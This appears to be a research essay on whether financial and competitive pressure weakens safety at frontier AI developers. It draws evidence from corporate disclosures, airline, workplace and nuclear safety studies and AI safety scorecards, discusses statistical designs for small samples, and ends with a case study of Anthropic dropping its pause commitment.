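This is a published dataset without a reported effect, so it can't yet show whether safety governance slows innovation. Its sample rules also make it less useful for studying frontier developers. A developer that increases its research spending steeply every year may never have the separate spikes that the method needs. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai are missing anyway because they were not listed during those years. Patents for safety technology would be better evidence of behaviour than an annual report, but a firm can patent a method and not use it.

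Interviews with employees get closer to what companies do. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of responsible AI has grown, the work has become more professional, and more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But employees still lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often didn't suit their daily work.

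Frontier developers could easily have the same problem, since a safety team anywhere needs time and authority to change a product. The finding recurs in so many studies that it is probably not peculiar to one company. But these studies don't show how large the problem is. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two used controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia.

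### Disclosures compared with incidents

Researchers can test companies' risk disclosures by comparing them with what later went wrong. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and matched 1,901 of them to SEC filings from before and after the incident. They used language models to classify each incident and each disclosed risk into one of 24 types, and checked samples by hand. In half of the matched incidents, no company involved had disclosed the relevant type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing.

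Companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in 67% of incidents where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the legal standard, which requires a company to disclose a risk if a reasonable investor would consider it important, because harm to the public often costs the company nothing.

The same standard may make the largest companies' filings less informative than other firms'. A misleading AI-generated image in Google Search is trivial relative to Alphabet's revenue, but the same mistake might matter to a small firm's investors. A catastrophe would matter to investors in any company, but many of the smaller failures that might precede it would not.

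Large companies carry a lot of weight in this study because the researchers counted incidents instead of firms. Five very different companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the matched incidents.

| Company | Incidents whose type of risk it had disclosed beforehand |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 93% |
| Alphabet | 44% |
| Meta | 41% |
| Amazon | 5% |

An average would be a poor guide to any of these firms, and so would a rule based on size. Tesla's figure is high because it had warned about accidents with its driver-assistance features before most of them happened.

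The study still misses important developers. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet, and Anthropic was among the private companies with the most, but neither had SEC filings to match. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) point to another weakness in the filings. They examined more than 7,800 reports that companies filed about significant AI events and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. They want Congress to reverse changes from 2012 that they say let large private firms avoid public reporting.

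Disclosure can still affect safety. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Firms may also respond to rivals' accidents. *Does the Market Value Attention to Data Privacy* (Leiponen, Boroomand and Vasudeva, 2022) found that US firms wrote more about privacy after a competitor suffered a breach or became subject to European privacy rules. Frontier developers watch one another closely, so an accident at one could similarly lead the others to write more about safety. But the mine operators had to publish injury records, and that requirement is much harder to meet with words alone than a requirement to give a general warning.

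### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have published comparable accident records for decades. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to find out whether airlines became less safe when they made less money. For airline $i$ in year $t$, the model sets the expected number of accidents at

$$E(n_{it})=D_{it}\,e^{X_{it}\beta}.$$

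Here $D_{it}$ is the number of departures. $X_{it}$ contains the previous year's profit margin and other characteristics, such as the average length of flights, and $\beta$ contains their coefficients. The model uses the previous year's profit margin because an accident can reduce profits in the year it happens, which could make low profits look like a cause of the accident.

The coefficient on the profit margin was −0.969, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents ($0.969\times0.076$). For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The standard error was 0.537, so this estimate alone is only moderately convincing. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which rules out the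 explanation that some airlines simply have better managers.

Rose also divided the airlines by size and examined *incidents*, meaning hazards that did not end in serious injury or damage. The table shows the change associated with each extra percentage point of profit margin, comparing each airline with itself over time.

| Airlines | Departures a year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
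|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large | Over 225,000 | −0.7% | +0.7% |

There were only six large airlines, including American, Delta and United, and the estimated effect on their accidents is not distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.8% to +0.5%, so the true effect could be as strong as at medium airlines. The incident data show a statistically clear difference by size, but airlines report many of these incidents themselves. A profitable airline may report more because it takes safety more seriously, so more reported incidents at large airlines need not mean more danger.

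Rose suggests two main reasons why profits might matter less for safety at large airlines. These airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may inspect them more closely. The first reason also applies to frontier developers, but the second hardly does, because no American agency inspects AI models as thoroughly as the FAA inspects aircraft. If close inspection keeps large airlines safe, their record gives little reason to expect the same of large AI developers.

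A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by BYU, found a more complicated link between profits and accidents. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's profits were above or below its goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The researcher, Madsen, suspects that managers who are close to a financial target cut back on safety to reach it, perhaps without fully intending to. If so, an AI developer just short of a revenue goal may be more worrying than one in serious financial trouble.

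### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether firms' finances affect safety in a much wider range of industries. They combined official injury records for 2002 to 2009 from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 listed firms that owned them. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had about 5.6% more injuries the following year. For a typical workplace in the sample, that would be a rise from about 4.1 to 4.4 injuries per 100 employees.

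Firms with a lot of debt may differ from other firms in many ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash firms had:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let American companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits.
- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, injuries rose at companies with a lot of debt due for repayment.
- When oil prices rose, injuries fell at oil companies' other businesses, such as chemical plants, which could draw on the extra cash.

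In each case, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. The evidence from the financial crisis is the weakest, because injuries in the two groups were already following different trends. The oil comparison included only 19 oil companies. But it is hard to think of one hidden cause that would produce the same pattern in all three cases.

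Cohn and Wardlaw winsorised the firms' financial figures at the 1st and 99th percentiles but not their injury rates, so the worst outcomes stayed in the data. Larger firms had lower injury rates on average, but that doesn't show whether debt affects them less, and the main results don't give the effect of debt by firm size. The firms tested were listed before modern frontier developers existed.

Firms that are short of money can easily cut safety spending, because the saving is immediate while the benefits of safety take years to appear and are hard to measure. Injuries are expensive for firms as well as workers. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, although they advise treating that figure with caution. So firms under financial pressure may cut safety spending even when it would pay for itself in the long run.

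Studies of quite different businesses have found similar results. Most of the examples below come from other research that Cohn and Wardlaw cite, and the one about lenders comes from *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023).

| Companies | Financial strain | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Financial distress | Lost baggage and late arrivals |
| Trucking firms | Low valuation of the firm | Violations at roadside inspections |
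| Chinese coal mines | More debt | Deaths at work |
| Firms that sell products | More debt | Product recalls |
| US firms that broke loan conditions | Pressure from lenders | Workplace injuries |

Cohn and Wardlaw cite an exception, an earlier study in which firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. They object that its sample was small and that a firm can cut safety in ways that inspectors don't notice. Even so, a mechanism found in airlines, trucking and mining is more likely to apply to AI developers than one found in a single industry.

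Financial pressure can also weaken safety at very large companies. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was not close to running out of money, but the refinery's managers had budgets to meet, as the managers of a safety team at an AI company do.

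A frontier developer may be short of compute rather than cash. Anthropic had ample cash in 2026 but still rented computing power at short notice. Safety tests need some of the same chips that train models and serve customers. If developers respond to shortages by cutting the work with the least visible benefit, even a rich developer could cut its safety testing. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could if developers published how they divided their compute in months when chips were short.

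### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Competition is a different pressure from lack of money, and it can improve safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The new owners sold electricity in competitive markets instead of at regulated prices, as the utilities had, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

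Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Several measures of safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also generated more electricity. Hausman's own summary, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes a little more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved. Hausman explains that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, since a reactor that has to shut down has no electricity to sell.

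This is good evidence against the belief that competition always makes dangerous industries less safe. Nuclear plants resemble frontier developers more than builders or shops do, because there are few of them and an accident could harm millions of people who aren't customers. But a power company gains nothing by generating its electricity a month before its rivals, so Hausman's results don't test whether a race to be first makes firms less safe, which is the worry about AI. American reactors also need a licence from a regulator that can close them.

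The link between a product's safety and its continued revenue is the finding most likely to apply to AI. It gives a developer a reason to prevent failures that drive customers away, but much less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers.

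## What can be learned by comparing a handful of developers?

People who doubt that evidence from airlines or power companies applies to OpenAI can instead compare frontier developers with one another. Several organisations already grade developers on safety, mostly using documents the companies publish.

### Grades and scorecards

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

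| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

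Four companies' grades fell in six months and only Meta's rose. Some of this change is noise. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the index still lists its grade as a C+. The institute also changed its method by adding a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

Some of the evidence is about conduct, including how models perform on outside safety tests and what went wrong after release. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its own staff had used it widely for some time. But the Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are true. It doesn't grade their spending on protecting models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree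 it is safe, which is a policy position rather than safety behaviour.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares only documents. All twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 describe safeguards for released models, eleven describe security for the models themselves, and eight give conditions for halting development. These counts do not distinguish firm promises from weak ones. The eight include those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but according to the Future of Life Institute, all four companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

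The wording of the policies makes it harder to learn from comparing developers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' policies and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every peer would have scored 54%, three times the median.

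Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a policy. Twenty companies promised to publish one after a summit in Seoul in 2024, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six without one, including Mistral and MiniMax, and adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

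Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scores the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments, using evidence from the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

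A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero for protecting their models from theft, but a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. High scores can be just as misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make any. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise changed anything, since Wang and colleagues don't know what the companies would have done without it.

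*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure directly, using 100 indicators for thirteen developers of large general-purpose models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. They had also made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some developers did disclose less, however. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much compute it had used for training, but didn't in 2025.

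These two scorecards give opposite impressions of frontier developers. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies. IBM scored 53%. In the transparency index, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the five Forum members it covered were in a middle group that averaged 36. Whether frontier developers appear to behave better than other AI companies depends on which documents a researcher counts.

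### How much seven developers can show

Suppose three of seven developers have an independent safety board, and those three test their models for longer than the other four. There are

$$\binom{7}{3}=35$$

ways to choose three developers from seven. If boards made no difference and every grouping were equally likely, the three with boards would be the three longest testers one time in 35. That is a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and it is the best result that seven developers split this way can give. A researcher who would have been just as interested in boards that went with shorter testing has to double it to 0.057, which misses the usual 5% threshold. If the developers in third and fourth place swap positions, even the one-sided value rises to 0.057.

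| Developers | Developers with the trait | Possible groupings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 3 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 9 | 4 | 126 | 0.008 |

Developers differ in so many ways that it is easy to find a trait that perfectly separates those with long testing from the rest. If someone tries 20 unrelated traits, each shared by three of the seven, there is a 44% chance that at least one will match long testing perfectly by luck.

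In the safety index, the five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. There are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine, so the p-value is 0.008 and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the p-value doesn't show why answering and scoring well are linked. Part of the link is built in, because the reviewers used the survey answers as evidence and answering was one of the 37 indicators. Companies with good practices to report may also be keener to answer.

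Adding more companies makes the p-values smaller, but the results may again not generalise to frontier developers. The White House list reaches sixteen companies by including Adobe and Palantir, which are hardly frontier developers.

### When the sample is the whole population

Even data on every frontier developer can leave some uncertainty. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) explains that whether uncertainty remains after observing a whole population depends on the question being asked.

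In the safety index, the five companies with a published safety policy average 1.78, and the four without one average 0.64. The difference of 1.15 is a *descriptive* quantity, and its standard error is zero because no company is missing. How much publishing a policy raises a company's score also depends on what Anthropic would have scored without a policy and what Mistral would have scored with one. Nobody can observe those scores, even with complete data. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) makes the same point about a grocery store that records every purchase.

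For such a *causal* quantity, the uncertainty comes from which companies happened to publish a policy. Suppose they had done so at random. With $n_1$ companies that have a policy, $n_0$ that don't, and $n$ in total, the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{V_1}{n_1}+\frac{V_0}{n_0}-\frac{V_\tau}{n}.$$

$V_1$ and $V_0$ are the variances of companies' scores with and without a policy, and $V_\tau$ is the variance of the policy's effect across companies. Researchers can't estimate $V_\tau$ directly because they never see both scores for the same company. They usually leave it out, which makes the standard error somewhat too large. Without $V_\tau$, the scores in the table give a standard error of about 0.38.

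The gap of 1.15 is not convincing evidence, because the companies were not assigned to groups at random. Safety policies are also one of the six areas that the reviewers graded, so part of the gap comes from the grading itself.

With so few companies, it may be more useful to work out how wrong the assumption of random choice would have to be to overturn the result. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) takes this approach. In its simplest example, a researcher can see three of a population's six members, and their average is 0.1. If the average of the other three differs from that by at most $K$, the overall average is within $K/2$ of 0.1. The true average is 0.417, which falls in that range only if $K$ is at least about 0.63.

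The same reasoning applies to the policies. The conclusion that they raise scores holds if the two groups' scores would have differed by less than 1.15 without them. That assumption is hard to defend, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have longer records of safety research than the companies without policies. But people who disagree about it can at least argue over a specific number.

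### Following one developer over time

A developer that releases a dozen models provides a dozen observations. Researchers could record how long it tested each model and compare the releases that came within a month of a rival's launch with the rest. If three of the twelve came that soon after a launch, there are 220 ways to choose three releases from the twelve. If those three had the shortest tests, the one-sided p-value would be 1/220, or about 0.005, much lower than a comparison of seven developers can produce. Comparing releases from one developer also holds its owners and legal status roughly constant.

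The main danger is that something else changed at the same time. Tests may get shorter over the years because the developer automates them. If rivals' launches also become more frequent over those years, they will seem to have caused the shorter tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each release only with the ones just before and after it.

New laws are harder to study than rivals' launches because each takes effect only once. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, five months after the European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply, and developers had known for months that it was coming. With two years of monthly data on one developer, a researcher could compare the change in January 2026 with the change in every other month. Even if the January 2026 change were the largest of the 24, the p-value would be no lower than about 0.04,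 and the result would apply only to that developer.

### Building a substitute from other developers

A *synthetic control* is a weighted mix of other companies that followed the same path as a developer before some event. Researchers use it to estimate what the developer would have done without the event:

$$\text{effect}_t=Y_{1t}-\sum_{j} w_j\,Y_{jt},\qquad w_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

$Y_{1t}$ is the outcome at the developer being studied in period $t$, $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome at comparison company $j$, and $w_j$ is that company's weight. To study Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, researchers would find the mix of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI whose testing most closely tracked Anthropic's up to January. They would then check whether Anthropic's testing fell below the mix's.

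Because the weights are positive and add up to one, a mix can never be more extreme than its most extreme member, so the method fails for the largest developer. OpenAI had the most compute, and DeepMind, the closest of the other four, had about 9% less. No mix of those four can come closer than DeepMind alone, and a mix of retailers and banks would fall far short. Researchers can allow negative weights, but then they are extending a trend beyond the data. They can also ignore size and match developers only on past testing, which works if size doesn't affect what would have happened next.

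Even for a mid-sized developer like Anthropic, there may be no suitable companies to combine into a comparison. OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pledges, and some of them may have done so in response to Anthropic. The usual significance test is to repeat the analysis for each of the other companies and see whether the gap between Anthropic and its comparison is the largest. With five developers, the lowest possible p-value is 0.2.

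### Using shocks at the largest developers

*Granular Instrumental Variables* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2023) uses the fact that events at very large firms affect aggregate outcomes. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait's oil production collapsed for reasons unrelated to demand for oil, so economists can use that drop to estimate how demand responds to price.

In AI, the method could help show whether developers cut their testing when the rest of the industry does. Let $y_{it}$ be the change in testing at developer $i$ in quarter $t$, and $S_i$ the developer's share of compute. In the version that *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) describes, each developer responds to the size-weighted average, $y_{St}=\sum_i S_i\,y_{it}$:

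$$y_{it}=\phi\,y_{St}+\eta_t+u_{it}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the response that researchers want to know, $\eta_t$ is a shock that hits everyone, such as a recession, and $u_{it}$ is the developer's own shock. A simple regression would confuse $\phi$ with $\eta_t$, because a recession makes all developers cut testing together. So the researcher subtracts the simple average, $y_{Et}$, from the size-weighted one:

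$$z_t=y_{St}-y_{Et}=\sum_i\left(S_i-\frac1N\right)u_{it}.$$

The common shock and the response to the industry are the same for every developer, so they cancel out and leave only the developers' own shocks. The estimate of $\phi$ is then $\sum_t z_t\,y_{Et}$ divided by $\sum_t z_t\,y_{St}$.

But this works only if some developers are much larger than others. OpenAI has 28.4% of the five American developers' compute, where an equal share would be 20%. If a shock specific to OpenAI cuts its testing by ten days, $z_t$ moves by 0.84 days. The same shock at Anthropic, which has 19.4%, moves it by 0.06 days in the opposite direction. If all five were the same size, $z_t$ would always be zero. A single developer's decision can therefore greatly affect total testing but barely move the instrument.

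Including thousands of ordinary firms would make firm sizes far more unequal, but it would also undermine the method. A shortage of advanced chips affects every frontier developer but not bakeries, so it would no longer cancel out and would look like a shock specific to the developers. Gabaix and Koijen consider this kind of error the main threat to their method. They recommend checking what happened on the dates of the largest shocks and dropping dates with unusual common events.

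It is also unclear how strong the instrument would be in a large sample of firms. Ramachandran (2026), in *Inference with Granular Instruments in Large Panels*, shows that the instrument stays strong as the number of firms grows if the tail exponent of firm sizes is below 1. Between 1 and 2 it weakens slowly, and above 2 it weakens as fast as it would if no firm stood out. The estimate for AI developers ranged from about 0.35 to 2.8, which covers all three cases.

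The method has other requirements that five developers may not meet:

- Every developer has to respond to the industry in the same way. If they don't, *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* shows that the estimate may not even be a sensible average of their responses.
- The theory assumes many time periods, and five years of quarterly data provide only 20.
- Researchers need to know how strongly each developer reacts to common shocks. Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, show that one of Gabaix and Koijen's procedures can fail without this knowledge. Their own procedure works with few units, and they apply it to just twelve groups of investors, but it still needs a long series.

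### Looking at the worst outcomes

An average can stay the same while the worst cases get worse. *Quantile regression* estimates how a cause changes a chosen percentile of an outcome instead of its mean. Extreme-quantile methods do this for the 99th percentile or beyond, often by fitting a power law to the tail. Researchers could use them to study whether outside testing before release makes the worst 1% of AI incidents less severe. They would score each incident by the harm it caused, then compare the 99th percentile of those scores between models that outsiders had tested and other models.

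This needs a lot of incidents. If severity follows a power law with tail exponent $\zeta$, and $k$ incidents lie beyond the percentile, the standard error as a fraction of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\zeta\sqrt{k}}.$$

With 1,000 incidents and $\zeta=1$, only ten lie beyond the 99th percentile, and the error is about 32%. Reducing it to 10% would take 10,000 incidents in each group. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents in total, which would give an error of about 15% for each group if the incidents were split evenly. The result would also cover only the kinds of incidents that have already happened. To say anything about a catastrophe, researchers would have to assume that the tail keeps the same shape far beyond the worst incident on record.

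Applying the method to firms instead of incidents wouldn't single out the largest firms, because the firm at the 99th percentile for the share of its budget spent on AI may be a start-up with ten employees.

### Data that would make these designs workable

A lack of data limits these comparisons more than statistical technique does. None of the scorecards provides a regular series of data on what developers did, and the law covers only some of the necessary information.

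| Data | What it would be used for | Main legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of safety tests for each model | Following one developer, synthetic control | No express duty to publish them in California or the EU |
| Safety staff and safety compute each quarter | Synthetic control, granular instruments | No express duty to publish them in California or the EU |
| Training compute | Weighting developers by size | The EU requires developers to document it for regulators |
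| Serious incidents, with dates and severity | Extreme-quantile regression | California and the EU require reports to the authorities |
| Safety policies and dated changes to them | Dating the events to be studied | California requires large frontier developers to publish them |

California's law is the most useful for dating events. As METR quotes it, a large frontier developer must both write and comply with a published framework. If the developer makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The Future of Life Institute lists two more state laws in force or on the way, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and notes that the Illinois law requires independent audits.

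Much of this information goes to officials rather than researchers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly favour private disclosure. The report tracks practices at 13 companies, including public incident reporting, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

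Private access can still produce good research, as it does when economists use confidential census records. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their own staff use them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). If an outside body collected the same few measurements from each developer every quarter, it would soon have a better record of safety behaviour than any scorecard. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in a census, because a developer that knows its own figure can use a published average for five developers to work out the average for the other four.

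The records also have to start before a law takes effect. Otherwise, nobody can compare, for example, the length of a developer's safety tests before and after the law.

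## What can case studies establish about a frontier developer?

A researcher who has records from only one developer can still study how that company reached a decision. A *case study* explains what happened at one company, or a few, using detailed evidence such as memos, interviews and the order of events. Gabaix's account of the General Motors strike is a short example. Researchers can use a case study to investigate whether competition was a reason for a particular change in safety and how it led to that change, whereas a cross-firm study estimates how much safety changes on average when competition increases.

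### Choosing the case

How much other companies can learn from a case depends on why the researcher chose it. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008), by the political scientists Jason Seawright and John Gerring, defines several kinds of case by their position in a larger set. For example, if a regression predicts firms' safety effort, a firm is *typical* when its actual effort is close to the prediction and *deviant* when it is far from it. An *extreme* case has a very unusual value of the cause or the outcome. Researchers use typical cases to find out how a known relationship works, and deviant cases to look for causes that the regression missed.

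Frontier developers are extreme cases in computing power, but nobody can say whether one is typical or deviant in its safety behaviour. Judging that would require a prediction of how such a company would behave, and no cross-firm study provides one.

A single case can also be useful as a hard test of a claim. *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents caused brain damage in workers. The clinic picked one workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than sampling many. If workers there had brain damage, workers in more careless places probably did too. This is a *least-likely* case, where the claim has the smallest chance of holding. In a *most-likely* case, the claim should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there is strong evidence against it.

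Anthropic looks like a least-likely case for the claim that competition erodes safety. It is a public benefit corporation, had the best grade in the safety index, and was the first company to publish a policy of this kind for catastrophic risks. If competition made Anthropic cut back on testing its models, less committed companies would probably do the same, but if it didn't, we would learn little about xAI.

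But whether Anthropic is a hard test depends on the outcome being studied. Only a company that has promised to pause can withdraw that promise, so Anthropic is one of the easiest cases in which to find a broken pledge. It is a hard test of conduct, and GovAI found that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards when it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Its mission makes it a hard case even though it was under strong pressure not to pause, with huge computing bills and a share sale ahead.

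### Testing explanations of a single decision

*Process tracing* means testing explanations of one case against evidence about the steps that led to its outcome, much as detectives test their suspicions. A suspect who was in another city at the time of the murder is innocent, but being in town doesn't make anyone guilty. A suspect found holding a smoking gun is probably guilty, but most murderers aren't found with one, so its absence doesn't clear a suspect.

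The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four tests of an explanation, which differ in how strongly the explanation predicts the evidence and how surprising the evidence would be if the explanation were false. In the table, the first two columns of percentages are invented, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming a 50% initial probability that the explanation is true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it doesn't |
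|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Failing a hoop test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing one proves little. A smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation that passes it, but does little to weaken one that fails.

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. Suppose a company drops a safety rule, and there are two possible explanations. Either competition caused the change ($C$), or the firm learned that the rule was unworkable ($L$). For a piece of evidence $E$,

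$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid L)}.$$

Someone who finds $C$ and $L$ equally plausible starts with odds of 1 to 1. If the evidence is four times as likely under $C$ as under $L$, the odds become 4 to 1, and the probability of $C$ is $4/(4+1)$, or 80%. A reader who started with a 20% probability of $C$ would reach only 50% on the same evidence.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but only if it is independent of the first. If an executive gives the same explanation to two newspapers, the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

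### Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment?

Anthropic's public statements seem to support the view that competition explains the decision. One of its executives spoke of competitors "blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Suppose a company would make such statements 80% of the time if competition was the reason, and 20% of the time if it had found its own rule unworkable. This fourfold ratio gives a probability of 80% for $C$. But a company that had written an unworkable rule might also prefer to talk about its rivals. If the second figure is 60%, the probability of $C$ is only 57%. Nobody has measured these chances, so the 80% rests on a guess.

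Anthropic gave three reasons in a longer explanation published with the new policy. First, its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But an extensive laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

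Trouble with the tests is a reason to think the rule was unworkable. The difficulty of acting alone is harder to classify as a flaw in the rule or an effect of competition, because a company may be unable to afford a safeguard only because its rivals don't have to pay for it. According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a flaw in the rule, but a pause would be so damaging mainly because competitors would carry on.

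So $C$ and $L$ aren't really alternatives. One way to separate them is to ask whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge if every rival had made and kept the same one. It would have if competition was the whole reason for dropping it, but not if the rule was simply unworkable. A third possibility is that both problems contributed and neither would have been enough alone. If each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one third, and the company's statements are four times as likely when competition played a part, the probabilities become 44% for competition alone, 44% for both together, and 11% for the unworkable rule alone. Competition then very probably mattered, but it is only about as likely as not that it was sufficient.

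The new policy is better evidence than the interviews. According to GovAI, Anthropic will now adopt stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. We would expect such a condition if rivals' behaviour mattered to the decision. However, a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. This exception was narrow in 2023 and became broader in the second version of the policy, in 2024. The pledge had therefore depended on competitors' behaviour for some time, and competition doesn't explain why Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026 rather than a year earlier or later.

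Critics are less charitable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI lab's safety promises worthless. Many also expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. GovAI is milder, because it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and it prefers an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. But it faults the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding.

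If the critics are right that the pledge would never have restrained Anthropic, dropping it changed the company's words more than its behaviour. There is some evidence, though, that other parts of the policy affected what the company did. Anthropic says it developed filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests to comply with an earlier part of the policy, and that it did so at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but outsiders can test the filters.

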